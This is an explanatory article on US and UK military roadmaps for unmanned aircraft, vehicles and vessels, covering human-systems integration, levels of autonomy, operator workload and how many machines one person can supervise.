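# Unmanned systems roadmaps and human-systems integration for autonomous military platforms

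## Unmanned systems, their operators and human-systems integration

An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew on board, together with the control station, communication links and people that make it work. Newer documents often use the word "uncrewed", and the US Air Force uses the term "remotely piloted aircraft". Defence ministries publish long-range plans for these systems, usually called roadmaps, and many of the planners expect greater autonomy to let fewer people control more vehicles. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the discipline of designing a system while planning for the number, skills, training, workload and safety of the people who run it.

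The word "unmanned" describes only the vehicle. Cooke, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, call drones "not really unmanned", since pilots, sensor operators, maintainers and mission planners all work to keep them flying. They write that people tend to forget this staff, and that developers may have concentrated too much on the technology as a result. Designers have also given more attention to the aircraft than to the ground control station, which serves as its cockpit. McCauley and Matsangas (2004), in *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, similarly noted that the small surveillance drones of the time needed a trained observer to find and identify what was in the pictures they sent back.

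### Who flies an MQ-9

The US Air Force flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, mainly to collect intelligence and also to strike targets. According to the Air Force's January 2025 fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, the aircraft's basic crew is two people on the ground. A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. An enlisted sensor operator works the cameras and guides the weapons.

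For most of the aircraft's service life, these two did not handle its take-off or landing. In what the Air Force calls remote split operations, a launch and recovery crew at an airfield near the area of operations launches the aircraft, using an antenna within direct sight of it. A crew in the United States then flies the mission over a satellite link, and the forward crew takes the aircraft back for landing. The work is split because satellite signals take time to travel. A sensor operator on one such forward team told U.S. Air Forces Central that any delay during take-off or landing could harm the aircraft.

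Once the Reaper is on station, more people join the work. Air Combat Command's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission* counts a mission intelligence coordinator as the third member of the crew. In Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, an intelligence evaluator explains that the post exists because someone who is neither flying nor steering the camera has time to talk to the troops the aircraft supports and watch for changes in weather, terrain and threats. Elsewhere, a group of imagery analysts watches the live video, and their job includes telling a man with a gun from a woman with a child.

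The Air Force counted demand in combat air patrols (CAPs). Each CAP is one round-the-clock orbit, so it needs several crews to relieve one another, as well as mechanics for the aircraft. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015), a graphic of the posts behind one such patrol, shows pilots as a small minority. The largest groups are the 55 people in maintenance and the 30 in a video crew. The graphic also includes signals intelligence staff and weapons specialists, and mentions lawyers among those in constant contact with the pilots.

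The division of labour has changed recently. According to Air Combat Command's January 2026 fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, a crew in the United States controls the entire mission by satellite, including take-off and landing. An autopilot function now handles the moments when signal delay was most dangerous. Fewer people work at the airfield, where Air Force Reserve Command describes a satellite launch and recovery team of eight, compared with 30 to 150 people in earlier operations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, a spokesperson for the wing that trains Reaper crews says automatic take-off and landing still requires a human crew to keep the flight safe.

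### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

The change at the runway is in the kind of control. In remote control, or tele-operation, a person directly operates the vehicle or its equipment from a distance. In supervisory control, the person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. One mission can involve both. For example, a Reaper crew may supervise an automatic take-off and point the camera by hand an hour later.

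Military writers often describe the same difference by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* distinguishes three positions. A person in the loop commands a particular vehicle's path or payload. A person on the loop supervises the vehicles and can step in. A person off the loop has no control over the system while it acts. The department wanted future control stations to support all three, so that one operator could take closer control of a vehicle or let it act on its own as the mission required.

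How involved a person must be depends on what the machine can do unaided, and here the department distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows prescriptive rules and cannot depart from them. Autonomy is the ability to develop and select among courses of action to reach a goal, based on the system's information about the world, itself and the situation. An autonomous system follows broad rules that leave it room to deviate. An autopilot that holds a set course against the wind is automated, while a system that was given only a destination and worked out a new route when it found the usual one closed would be autonomous.

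The Department of Defense's older *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) makes much the same distinction, but adds that even an autonomous system pursues a goal that people have given it. The department also thought some tasks might be difficult for autonomy. For example, an autonomous system might struggle to avoid airspace affected by volcanic ash, because nobody can reliably predict at the start of an eruption where the ash will go.

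The same document grades the relation between person and machine on a scale of four levels, which the department described as the most commonly referenced one:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | A person makes all the decisions. The system may respond to sensor data with information but has no control of its own. |
| 2 | Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself once a person has switched them on. Person and automation do not run the same function at the same time. |
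| 3 | Human supervised | The system carries out a wide variety of activities under a person's general permission or direction. Either can start an action in response to sensor data, but the system only within its current tasks. |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | A person sets the goals. The system turns them into tasks and performs them without human interaction. A person can still change the goals or intervene in an emergency, possibly after a long delay. |

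"Fully autonomous" systems are less independent than the term implies, because people still choose the goals and keep some power to interrupt. The term is also not quite equivalent to "off the loop".

The scale is harder to apply to a real aircraft, because different functions can operate at different levels. A Reaper that lands itself while its crew watches has reached at least level 2 for landing, but its camera may stay at level 1 for the whole flight. Targeting follows its own rules, and the Department of Defense wrote in the FY2017-2042 roadmap that it had no weapon able to search for, select and engage targets independently of an operator's input. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised such scales in 2012 for focusing attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator share the work. Part of the difficulty was already visible in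 2011, when the department published its four fixed levels alongside a recommendation that the level should change during a mission with the operator's workload and apparent intent.

### The domains of human-systems integration

Human-systems integration (HSI) deals with how people and machines share work. The current US rule is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, of 1 April 2022. The Pentagon adopted the name Department of War in 2025, and its official list of such rules, *DoW Issuances*, still included the instruction in September 2026 with no amendment or successor. The department's *Human Systems Integration* page follows the instruction in defining HSI as a systems engineering process and programme management effort that analyses, designs and assesses a system across seven domains. Manpower, personnel and training concern the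 workforce, and the other four domains are human factors engineering, habitability, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability.

Human factors engineering fits equipment to human senses, minds and bodies. Its basic problem with unmanned aircraft is that the operator gets less sensory information than a pilot on board would. McCauley and Matsangas explain that a remote crew gets no engine noise, vibration or sense of motion, and sees less of the terrain, weather and other traffic. The control station has to make up for the missing information.

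Manpower is the number of posts that a system requires. In 2004 the US Army assigned up to 24 people to a system of three small drones, though usually only one was in the air at a time. Personnel concerns whether enough people with the right aptitudes and experience exist to fill those posts, and whether they stay. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in every year since fiscal 2016 the Air Force had employed fewer pilots and sensor operators in its remotely piloted aircraft units than it had authorised.

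New automation can add to the skills that operators must learn in training. When the Reaper gained automatic take-off and landing by satellite, students at its training wing had to learn to supervise these phases of flight, which specialists had previously handled. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an exercise in which students landed two aircraft at a base in North Dakota. An officer there described the crews as new to launch and recovery.

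Safety and occupational health deals with physical danger, which remains even when the cockpit is empty. Cooke and colleagues note that rocket launchers and manual recovery gear for drones have injured crews on the ground. Force protection and survivability deals with harm from an enemy. Satellite launch and recovery clearly helps here because, as Munguia writes in *SLR*, it reduces the need to place aircrew and equipment in contested areas. Habitability covers the living and working conditions that affect health, morale and the willingness to remain in the job. Drone crews have long complained about these conditions, and GAO found in its full 2020 report that the Air Force had not completed its own initiatives on their quality of life.

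HSI is often treated as another name for human factors, but it also has to trace how a change in one domain affects the others. Cooke and colleagues describe a display that lays computer-drawn waypoints over the operator's video. A designer adds the overlay to improve situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. But the overlay also clutters the screen and can increase workload, and the service may then need different training or different recruits. A designer who tested only the display could miss these effects and judge the overlay a success. Cutting crew numbers can cause similar problems if the smaller crew needs rarer skills or more rest.

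### What a roadmap is and what it promises

A roadmap is a published long-term plan for unmanned systems. In the United States, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the Pentagon's chief buyer, issued the 2011 roadmap, which covered 25 years. To prepare its successor, a team from across the department reviewed more than two dozen existing strategies and studied technology trends in industry and universities. Both roadmaps address the armed services, which decide on investments, and the companies that hope to sell to them.

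The Department of Defense's unmanned systems roadmaps do not order anyone to buy anything. The department described the FY2017-2042 roadmap as "overarching strategic guidance". It lists the department's request of about $4.2 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal 2017, but the money came through the ordinary budget. The 2011 roadmap opens with fictional scenes from the 2030s, including one in which ground robots clean up radioactive contamination in Alaska day and night while their operators only monitor. The department stated that such scenes were not requirements and that each service would identify its own needs and decide what to fund through the joint requirements process of the time. A different process replaced that one in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A roadmap is therefore good evidence of what planners expected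 but weak evidence of what the services later did. An instruction such as 5000.95 has more force because it sets policy that programmes must follow.

The Department of Defense's expectations for operators have stayed fairly constant. In 2011 it complained that unmanned systems were adding to the strain on military manpower. Its remedy was autonomy, which would reduce workload, save people and money, and let the operator "work the mission" instead of working the system. In the successor document, the department similarly expected autonomy to end the need for constant human input, lighten the operator's mental load and eventually allow "one operator for many systems".

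Autonomy is meant to reduce both the number of operators and the work each one does, but these goals compete. If autonomy halves the attention a vehicle needs, a commander may respond by giving each operator two vehicles. The force then needs fewer operators per vehicle, but each is as busy as before, and perhaps busier, since switching between vehicles also takes effort. Planners recognized some of this in the 2011 roadmap, which warns that automated assistance changes the nature of a task as well as making it easier, and that autonomy can draw human attention away from oversight in dangerous matters. In the later roadmap, the department called for better testing to ensure that working with complex machines would not slow operators' decisions or increase their workload.

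The Reaper's new way of landing needs eight people at an airfield that once needed at least 30, which fits the hopeful view that autonomy reduces human work. It does not by itself reduce the work of the analysts who watch the video, and the pilot now supervises a landing that someone else used to fly. The plans leave open how much human work autonomy removes, and how much it moves to other people or changes from steering to watching.

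## What United States roadmaps have said about operators since 2007

The Pentagon used to plan for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels in separate documents. Its last aircraft-only plan, published in August 2005, forecast robotic aircraft that would carry cargo, strike distant targets and fight other aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* The department combined the separate plans into one integrated roadmap in December 2007 and issued new editions for fiscal 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2017. Each looks 25 years ahead, so together they show how official expectations of operators changed over a decade. More recent direction on drones comes from other sources, including the Replicator initiative of 2023 and a memorandum of July 2025.

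### 2007: a modified role or a replaced operator

*Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* (Gilmore, 2007) describes the launch of the first integrated edition of the roadmap. Dyke Weatherington, deputy director of the Pentagon's task force on unmanned aircraft, told reporters that the roadmap covered how the military should develop, buy and integrate unmanned technology in the air, on land and at sea.

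The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* has a short section on human-systems integration, which lists the work that people would still do with highly autonomous systems. They would set objectives and rules of engagement, interpret sensor data, diagnose faults, authorise weapons and maintain the equipment. Moving the person away from the vehicle was therefore "a modification rather than an elimination" of the human role. The planners also asked developers to consider how the services would select and train operators, how many would be available, and how field conditions might degrade their performance.

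The planners warned that putting information on a screen does not automatically give the operator situation awareness. They wrote that a first-rate sensor does little good if the operator cannot easily interpret its output or fit it into the wider mission.

One page later, a passage on computer processors gives a very different aim: "the ultimate goal is to replace the operators" with a machine that thinks at least as fast, remembers at least as much and responds as a trained and experienced person would. The planners did not reconcile the two passages. Both come from a chapter that covers 17 technical topics in alphabetical order, so different specialists may have written them. A contractor could have cited the chapter to support either designing a system around its operator or eliminating the operator.

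The 2007 planners expected autonomy to reduce staffing and radio traffic, and to let vehicles work beyond the operator's line of sight. In bomb disposal, the added distance mattered for safety. An operator who guided a robot's arm by camera generally had to stay close enough for a direct radio link, which could put that person inside the danger zone. An arm that could grasp and twist by itself would let the operator move back, even if it did not reduce staffing.

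Some of the proposed improvements for operators needed no autonomy. The planners wanted common controls for all unmanned systems, so that one station could run several types of vehicle, operators could easily hand vehicles to one another, and they would need less retraining when they moved between types. This depended mainly on the services agreeing on standards.

With more onboard processing, a vehicle could also interpret its own sensor data and send operators a short text report instead of video. The Department of Defense expected that rules of engagement would have to evolve to "trust" such a report. An operator who receives only the report is less likely to spot a mistake than one who can watch the video. However, the planners judged that automatic target recognition in natural conditions was at least a decade away, and that computers would not understand natural speech in the coming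 decade either.

### 2009: one controller for several vehicles

In its *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), the Department of Defense hoped to reduce the number of operators per vehicle. At the time, each vehicle needed several controllers, or one at best. The department wanted a single controller to monitor several vehicles working as a team, including teams that mixed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. It also expected the controls to change from joysticks and touch screens to hand signals and eventually to ordinary language.

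The planners wanted autonomy on the surface and underwater for different reasons. For surface vessels, they wanted to reduce the operator's workload until one person could control several boats. Underwater, sound and light carry little data or do not carry it far, so a vehicle without a cable has to work largely without direct human control. Tethered vehicles under an operator's direct control generally did the tasks that need a lot of data, such as handling objects. A submersible may therefore be highly autonomous because communication with it is so limited, and its autonomy is little indication of how many such vehicles one person could supervise.

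The Department of Defense was more cautious about weapons. It expected to automate many steps in the firing sequence, but a person would keep full control of the decision to fire "for a significant period into the future". The planners thought full automation of that decision was unlikely until the department had resolved questions about law, safety and rules of engagement.

The 2009 edition is also the frankest about how automation might change the armed services as organisations. Under the label "clash of cultures", the planners predicted that the services would need fewer people to crew vehicles but probably more to maintain them, so support staff would make up a larger share of the force and require more money and equipment. The services would still need experienced middle-ranking and senior leaders who understood tactics to direct the autonomous systems. But such leaders normally learn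 their trade in junior combat posts, and better control stations would not make up for having fewer of those posts.

The planners listed other obstacles too:

- When unmanned programmes threatened the budgets or careers of people who operated crewed systems, the crewed systems "invariably win out".
- Some expectations of unmanned systems came from films, books and over-enthusiastic vendors, and led the forces to ask for things that the technology could not do.
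- The services had sent some systems to war without full testing, with good reason in the planners' view, and then had to correct weaknesses in the field. This could mean changing both the equipment and the training.

The department classed all of these main problems with people as "challenges", meaning obstacles it could overcome by itself if it chose to. It used "risks" for matters partly outside its control, such as shrinking budgets and the limits of batteries.

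### 2011: working the mission

By 2011 the shortage of people had become a central argument for autonomy. The Air Force was expanding its round-the-clock drone patrols while tight budgets limited its staff. General Norton Schwartz, then its chief of staff, said the trend could not continue indefinitely and that automation should reduce the manpower needed to operate the aircraft and process their data.

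General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was a waste of manpower to have an analyst stare at "Death TV" video for hours to find a single target. In the FY2011-2036 roadmap, the Department of Defense proposed software that would notice changes in a scene, recognise faces and pick out key words or voices in intercepted communications. It also reported that analysts watched most video live, after which the services stored it without fully analysing it. Automation might therefore produce analysis that nobody had time to do before, rather than free many analysts for other work.

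In this edition, the department envisioned unmanned systems working with crewed ones while "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" that the unmanned part of the force required. As part of this vision, operators would "work the mission" by deciding which road to watch and what the movement on it means, rather than work the system by doing tasks such as keeping a vehicle on course. The planners thought this would require more than a better interface. They wanted developers to design the whole autonomous system around the person's role, so that person and machine could share information in a form both could use.

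The warning about lost human attention appears in a list of autonomy's possible drawbacks. Commanders might have less command over parts of the force, the force might respond less well to the unexpected, and people might stop paying attention to "vital oversight" where mistakes could kill. The Department of Defense advised caution about handing decisions to self-learning software and suggested constraining some operations to permit autonomy in others, but it did not suggest how to keep a supervisor attentive.

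The planners took the idea that automation changes the task from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote in 1997 about how people might interact with software agents. If automation also creates new work, such as checking what the machine has done and working out why it did it, a planner has to study the new job before cutting any posts, not just subtract the steps that were automated. The department did not apply this reasoning to its own forecast. In the next passage, it again promises a lighter workload and a smaller staff.

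The plans for groups of vehicles contain a similar tension. The planners described "collaborative autonomy", in which a team of unmanned systems would coordinate its activities toward a common goal "without human oversight". People would make strategic decisions for the team and give up direct control of any single vehicle. This was one of the planners' main hopes for a smaller force, yet a few pages earlier they had warned about the loss of oversight. Collaborative autonomy can be compatible with oversight if a person supervises the team's goals and results while the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves. But the supervisor would then have to notice from the group's behaviour that one member had gone wrong.

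A system that adapts to surprises is useful in war, but its flexibility makes it harder to predict, and commanders need some predictability before they will trust it. The planners noted that software cannot reconsider a problem in light of the commander's intent, and that an algorithm that excels at the problems its makers had in mind may "fail, and fail badly" at others. They proposed realistic operational testing, including "red teams" that look for bad behaviour, and safeguards to limit the damage.

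People would continue to make decisions to use force for the foreseeable future. In 2011, a person made every engagement decision for armed unmanned systems, so these systems were at the lowest of the department's four levels of autonomy. However, the United States had for decades defended crewed ships and installations with weapons that had modes in which a person only supervised.

### 2013: a requirement to use fewer people

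Weatherington also presented the next edition, by then as head of the Pentagon's office for unmanned warfare and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* (Garamone, 2013) described it as a report to Congress shaped by strategy and "budget realities". The 2014 budget cut funding for developing and buying unmanned aircraft by 33.4 percent from the year before.

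The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) states that future unmanned systems must be more efficient, more effective and better able to survive in defended areas, and must also "reduce manpower requirements to operate and support unmanned systems". In 2011 the department had described manpower savings as something autonomy could bring. It now made them a requirement for new systems, though it did not specify how many posts would be saved.

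The word "support" makes this demand harder to meet. In 2009 the planners had expected to need more maintainers as crew numbers fell. A system that moved ten people from the control station to the hangar would meet a target for operators but not this one. The department also planned to maintain its vehicles with a flexible mix of manufacturers, other contractors and its own staff. Some of the work could therefore pass from military personnel to contractors, which would reduce the number of military posts even if the total amount of labour stayed the same.

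Tight budgets gave planners a reason to want fewer people, but they also threatened the research that might have made that possible. The Department of Defense expected greater automation to make the systems more effective, and it acknowledged that limited funding for science and technology could affect the new technologies it was counting on.

### 2017: from operator to mission manager

The Department of Defense's FY2017-2042 roadmap had four main themes: interoperability, autonomy, secure networks and human-machine collaboration. It called the last of these "the ultimate objective", and the planners expected people to value machines as "critical teammates". The 2007 planners had already extended the term "team member" to unmanned systems, but the newer roadmap gave the idea its own chapter.

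The chapter begins by criticizing past purchases. Developers had usually built each interface for one type of vehicle or one domain, which left the department with many control stations that did not work together. They had also concentrated on controlling the individual vehicle and neglected its task.

The planners wanted each operator to control several unmanned systems in future, which would move the person's role "from operator towards mission manager". A mission manager might direct different kinds of vehicles to search a wide area together, or to inspect a target from several sides. If one vehicle lost its link, another could relay its communications. The manager needs to know what each machine is doing and what it will do next, and has to get this information from the display. A pilot steering an aircraft already knows much of it because the aircraft is carrying out the pilot's commands.

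The Department of Defense divided its goals for interfaces into three periods:

| Period | What the interface should make possible |
|---|---|
| Near term | One operator supervises several unmanned systems. Cues make the automation's behaviour easier to follow. Person and machine can change who does what during a task. The operator gets better decision support and can give commands by voice as well as by other means. |
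| Mid term | The machine predicts outcomes, which helps the operator to allow for delays in control and to ask "what if" questions. Person and machine share decisions and tasks. The system monitors the situation and the operator, and offers criticism, reminders and prompts that direct attention. Operators can hand vehicles over more easily and catch up quickly after a loss of communications. |
| Long term | The machine infers what the person intends. It plans and carries out tasks while a person oversees it and can override it. It understands natural language. |

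In 2009 the department presented control of several vehicles by one person as a distant development, but in this roadmap it is the first near-term goal. Some help for the operator, including the cues and the decision support, was due at the same time. The prompts that direct attention, the improved handovers and the means of catching up after lost communications were not due until the middle period. A person with several vehicles would need these later aids early, to notice which vehicle is in trouble, pass one to a colleague when there are too many, and find out what a vehicle did while it was out of contact. If the services had followed the sequence exactly, operators would have taken on the extra vehicles before they had all the tools for managing them.

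The long-term goals change the operator's job again, because the machine drafts the plan and the operator mainly judges it. The power to override is useful only if the operator can see that the plan is wrong and has time to act. The department also wanted autonomous systems to make decisions that must happen faster than a human can react, as in missile defence. A person can set the conditions for these decisions in advance or switch the system off, but cannot review each decision as it occurs.

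The planners imagined a similar division of labour for armed "wingmen", unmanned systems that accompany troops or crewed vehicles. Such a machine could do most of the work of identifying and tracking targets, ranking threats and assessing damage after an attack, leaving the operator free to concentrate on the threat and the decision to engage. The operator would still make that decision, but with information the machine had selected. The 2007 planners had raised a similar issue about trusting a text report.

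### Whether training can solve the teaming problem

The Department of Defense wrote in its chapter on autonomy that training operators and other team members effectively, and developing the machines further, would overcome the challenges of human-machine teaming. Both sides of the team would come to understand their common objectives, their separate roles and how they depended on each other. The department would then apply what it had learned to later, more autonomous systems.

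The planners gave no evidence for this confidence, and their own summary gives reason to doubt it. The 17 challenges they listed for unmanned systems include "lack of understanding human-machine interactions", a lack of trust and a lack of refined interfaces. An instructor can teach a pilot how to respond to an engine failure because engineers know how engines fail and what works afterwards. If nobody yet understands how an operator with four vehicles will behave when one of them misreads its surroundings, it is much less clear what to teach.

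The department's position is easier to defend if exercises are also used to find where crews misunderstand a machine, so that developers can change it. The planners proposed something close to this for trust, a "campaign of learning" in which crewed and unmanned systems would work together. But training is a poor remedy for a display that leaves out what the operator needs to know. People can learn to work around such a display, but doing so uses up attention.

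Other parts of the roadmap address the design problem more seriously. The planners asked for tests in which researchers deliberately vary the machine's reliability and the limits of its competence, including in unusual situations such as poor communications. These tests would help show whether operators have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on the machine only as far as its reliability in the situation justifies. An appendix on acquisition also calls for a shared technical vocabulary for human-machine interaction, so that developers prepare operators and machines together instead of combining them only at the end.

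The Department of Defense predicted that robots would evolve from tools into full teammates and take over certain tasks, but it described those tasks as "not fully defined as of yet". Until someone defines them, it is difficult to say which skills the human teammates will need or how many of them there should be.

### How the services' plans differed

The individual services' own plans gave somewhat different reasons for changing the operator's role. The Air Force put the most weight on saving manpower. Its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft proposed having one pilot control several aircraft and described a future "leaner" Air Force. In 2010 its study *Technology Horizons* identified greater autonomy as the most important theme for the service's future research. The study promised large gains in capability, along with savings in manpower and cost, if the Air Force implemented autonomy correctly.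 The Department of Defense reprinted this passage in its 2011 roadmap.

In the FY2017-2042 edition of its roadmap, the Department of Defense drew on the Air Force's *RPA Vector*, a February 2014 plan for remotely piloted aircraft up to 2038. The department cited the plan for the distinction between people who are in, on and off the loop, and again when noting that technology would make it possible to build systems that select and attack targets independently. The loop terms were older, and the department had already written of a "human in the loop" in its 2007 roadmap.

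The Navy's reasons had more to do with danger and distance. In 2009, the Department of Defense said the overall goal for future mine clearance was to "take the sailor out of the minefield". A navy can do that without reducing its staff, since the sailor may operate the mine-hunting vehicle from a ship at a safe distance. Success would then mean fewer people at risk, regardless of how many vehicles each operator controlled.

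The Army issued a roadmap for unmanned aircraft covering 2010 to 2035. DefenceTalk's *US Army Roadmap for Unmanned Aircraft Systems 2010-2035* reproduces the Army's description of it as a "strategic communication tool" with no directive force. The roadmap's concepts were not tied to particular funding, personnel or programmes, and the Army said nobody should use them to drive requirements. Experiments and evaluations would first have to confirm the main ideas, and the Army planned to review the roadmap every two years.

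### Measures, owners and deadlines

The 2007 roadmap has six broad goals on matters such as cooperation between the services, common equipment, safe operation and cost. None mentions the number of operators or their workload. The Department of Defense expected later editions to add methods, measures and assignments of responsibility.

Congress had already set firm targets for unmanned vehicles in a law for fiscal 2001. The goal was for one third of the aircraft in the operational deep-strike force to be unmanned by 2010, and one third of the ground combat vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme by 2015. These targets counted only vehicles, so a service could have met them with any number of people at the controls.

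In 2009 the Department of Defense did add measures, listing eight goals and giving each objective at least one metric, a reporting interval and a data source. The goal closest to the operator's work was to support research that would increase automation and lead to "appropriate levels of autonomy". Its two metrics were the share of requirements documents in which unmanned systems might be relevant and the level of investment in autonomy. The second would show progress whenever the department spent more, even if operators found their work no easier.

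The remaining metrics include secure communications, collision avoidance, testing delays, the cost of supporting each vehicle and the share of time that vehicles are available. None measures how many people control a vehicle, their workload or how often they make mistakes. The omission is striking because the same document describes the change from several controllers per vehicle to several vehicles per controller. The department could easily have counted controllers and vehicles.

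The 2009 planners also recommended actions, many with a deadline and a responsible organisation. One was to calculate what it cost to correct systems that the services had fielded without formal testing, including the cost to training. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the body of senior officers that reviews what the forces say they need, endorsed the 2009 edition in a memorandum reproduced in Department of Defense briefing slides. The department therefore had a way to follow up on goals, but the planners had not given it a measure of the operator's job.

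In the FY2017-2042 edition, the Department of Defense named no office responsible for the interface goals, set no test for when an operator had become a mission manager, and gave no year for "near term." The department was much more precise in the same edition about its plans for moving sensor data. It scheduled a tactical link for a limited number of sensor platforms by fiscal 2022, a system of universal satellite gateways by fiscal 2023, and a common picture of the whole network by fiscal 2024.

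The difference arises partly because engineers can specify a satellite gateway and check whether it works, while "shared awareness" between a person and a machine is harder to define. But the department could have set partial measures for interfaces too, such as the number of vehicles an operator can supervise in a given mission, the time the operator takes to notice a fault, or the share of important events the operator misses. Without such measures, a programme manager can report that one person now controls four vehicles and claim to have met the first near-term goal, regardless of how well that person controls them.

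## What other countries' plans say about operators

The United Kingdom has set out its plans for unmanned systems in several documents instead of one recurring roadmap. Three bear most directly on operators. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) is a concept note that looks ahead to 2035 and is meant to guide later policy. The ministry also published *Defence Drone Strategy* (2024), which is mainly about how to buy drones faster, and *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which allocates money over four years. These British documents do not show what Australia, Japan, South Korea or NATO as a whole expect of operators.

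The concept note provides no funding, so it resembles the American roadmaps more than the investment plan does. Both later documents come from governments that have since left office. Official web pages attribute the drone strategy to the Sunak government, and the UK Ministry of Defence's page for the investment plan lists the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026 as its publisher.

The table compares the three on the operator's role, savings in people, training, and responsibility for human factors.

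| | 2018 concept note | 2024 drone strategy | 2026 investment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | Oversees fast machine actions, intervenes when a machine reaches its limits and judges risk | Does the tasks "that only humans can do" | Works in a force that mixes crewed and unmanned ships, aircraft and vehicles |
| Saving people | Expects smaller headquarters and savings in routine data work, without a figure | Expects to free people for other tasks, without a figure | Plans for the regular forces to grow |
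| Training | Calls live and simulated training essential, without a budget or date | Makes no commitment on training operators | Funds a taskforce that joins people, data and machines, and more drone activity on a training area in Canada |
| Owner for human factors | Names none | Names none among six areas of governance | Gives a new centre charge of common standards and assurance models, without mentioning operators in that remit |

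### The operator as overseer

The oldest account of the operator's job, from the UK Ministry of Defence in 2018, is also the fullest. The ministry expected machines on both sides of a battle to act and react faster than people could follow, and it gave two reasons for keeping them under human oversight. First, machines that interact can produce behaviour that none of their managers wanted. The ministry's example was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems triggered one another and briefly wiped trillions of dollars from the US stock market. Second, a machine may meet a situation beyond its ability, and a person then has to take over.

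The ministry wanted operators to adjust how closely they controlled each machine as the mission went on. It based this on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them room to decide how. An operator could leave a vehicle to itself on a low-risk task, such as watching an empty road, and give full attention to one in an ambiguous situation. Humans would still be responsible for judging the risk. In its FY2017-2042 roadmap, the Pentagon also asked for control stations that let one operator move between closer and looser control, but the British planners treated the choice of level as part of command.

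The ministry also wanted operators to be less tied to particular vehicles, because a drone that only one person can control is useful to the team only when that person is able to act. It therefore proposed a pool of machines that many people could use, with limits set in advance on what each person could do. A watchkeeper in an operations room, for instance, should not be able to fly a complex aircraft but could, with permission, briefly take over its camera and point the pilot towards a target. Someone would have to track who had borrowed what, and the controls would have to be simple enough that people did not need retraining for every new machine.

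The UK Ministry of Defence's scheme depends on automated alerts. While a machine works alone, the ministry wanted alerts to reach the operator early enough for that person to understand the problem, decide and act, but it did not say how much time this would take. Its note also explained why this is difficult. Automated systems tend either to fail abruptly at the limit of their abilities or to detect that limit late and hand over at a moment of high stress to someone who has not been paying close attention. An alert helps only in the second case, and only if it comes early enough.

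The ministry suggested a way to keep operators engaged, which the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap did not. People pay more attention when they search for a known object or explore a scene for anything odd than when they only monitor a system, so the ministry wanted designers to build the operator's work around searching and exploring. It also wanted the system to measure the operator's workload and take on tasks when it became too high, which resembles the Pentagon's mid-term goal of a system that monitors its operator.

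The ministry also recognized that a person can have the power to decide without having a real choice. If software filters the information so that only one option looks rational, the operator approves it, creating what the ministry called "the illusion of a human made decision". Requiring a person to approve each strike does not prevent this. The operator would also need to see some of what the software left out, which adds to the reading and judging the software was supposed to reduce.

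Some of the note's division of labour reflects what machines could do when it was written. The planners thought machines were good at sorting structured data but poor at understanding context, improvising and handling objects delicately, so they expected tasks such as an assault through city buildings to be among the last to be automated. In such an assault, a soldier has to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun. The ministry acknowledged that computers were already overtaking people at recognising images. It restricted its conclusions to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and said they would no longer be valid if machines approached the general ability of a human brain.

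### How many machines for each person

Unusually, the 2018 planners gave figures for the operator's capacity. They cited a working memory limit of about seven items, or two or three when the items keep changing, and army doctrine that a commander should have no more than five subordinate groupings. They called it "simplistic" to assume that automation would effortlessly increase the number of things one person could command.

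In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the UK Ministry of Defence's research agency) and the defence company Qinetiq studied operators who handled up to four or five systems at once. According to the ministry, operators could cope provided that no single system needed concentrated attention. They could sustain watching four video feeds from drones that circled areas of interest. But flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all of an operator's attention, and operators then ignored the other systems whether or not they intended to.

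The note then cites a much larger figure from research published in 2004, which found that one operator could control a swarm of 80 or more aircraft if the swarm appeared as a single entity. The two results are compatible because an operator who gives one instruction to a swarm has only one object to attend to, however many aircraft it contains. But the operator also knows less about each aircraft and may not notice when one goes wrong.

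Reliability also limits how many machines one operator can handle. The ministry reported that when each operator has more machines, a drop in reliability quickly reduces trust in the whole system, and that low trust adds to the operator's mental work, presumably because the operator starts checking what the machines are doing. A ratio that works in a trial with dependable vehicles may therefore fail in the field with jammed or damaged ones. The Pentagon's first near-term interface goal in 2017 was one operator for several systems, with no condition about reliability.

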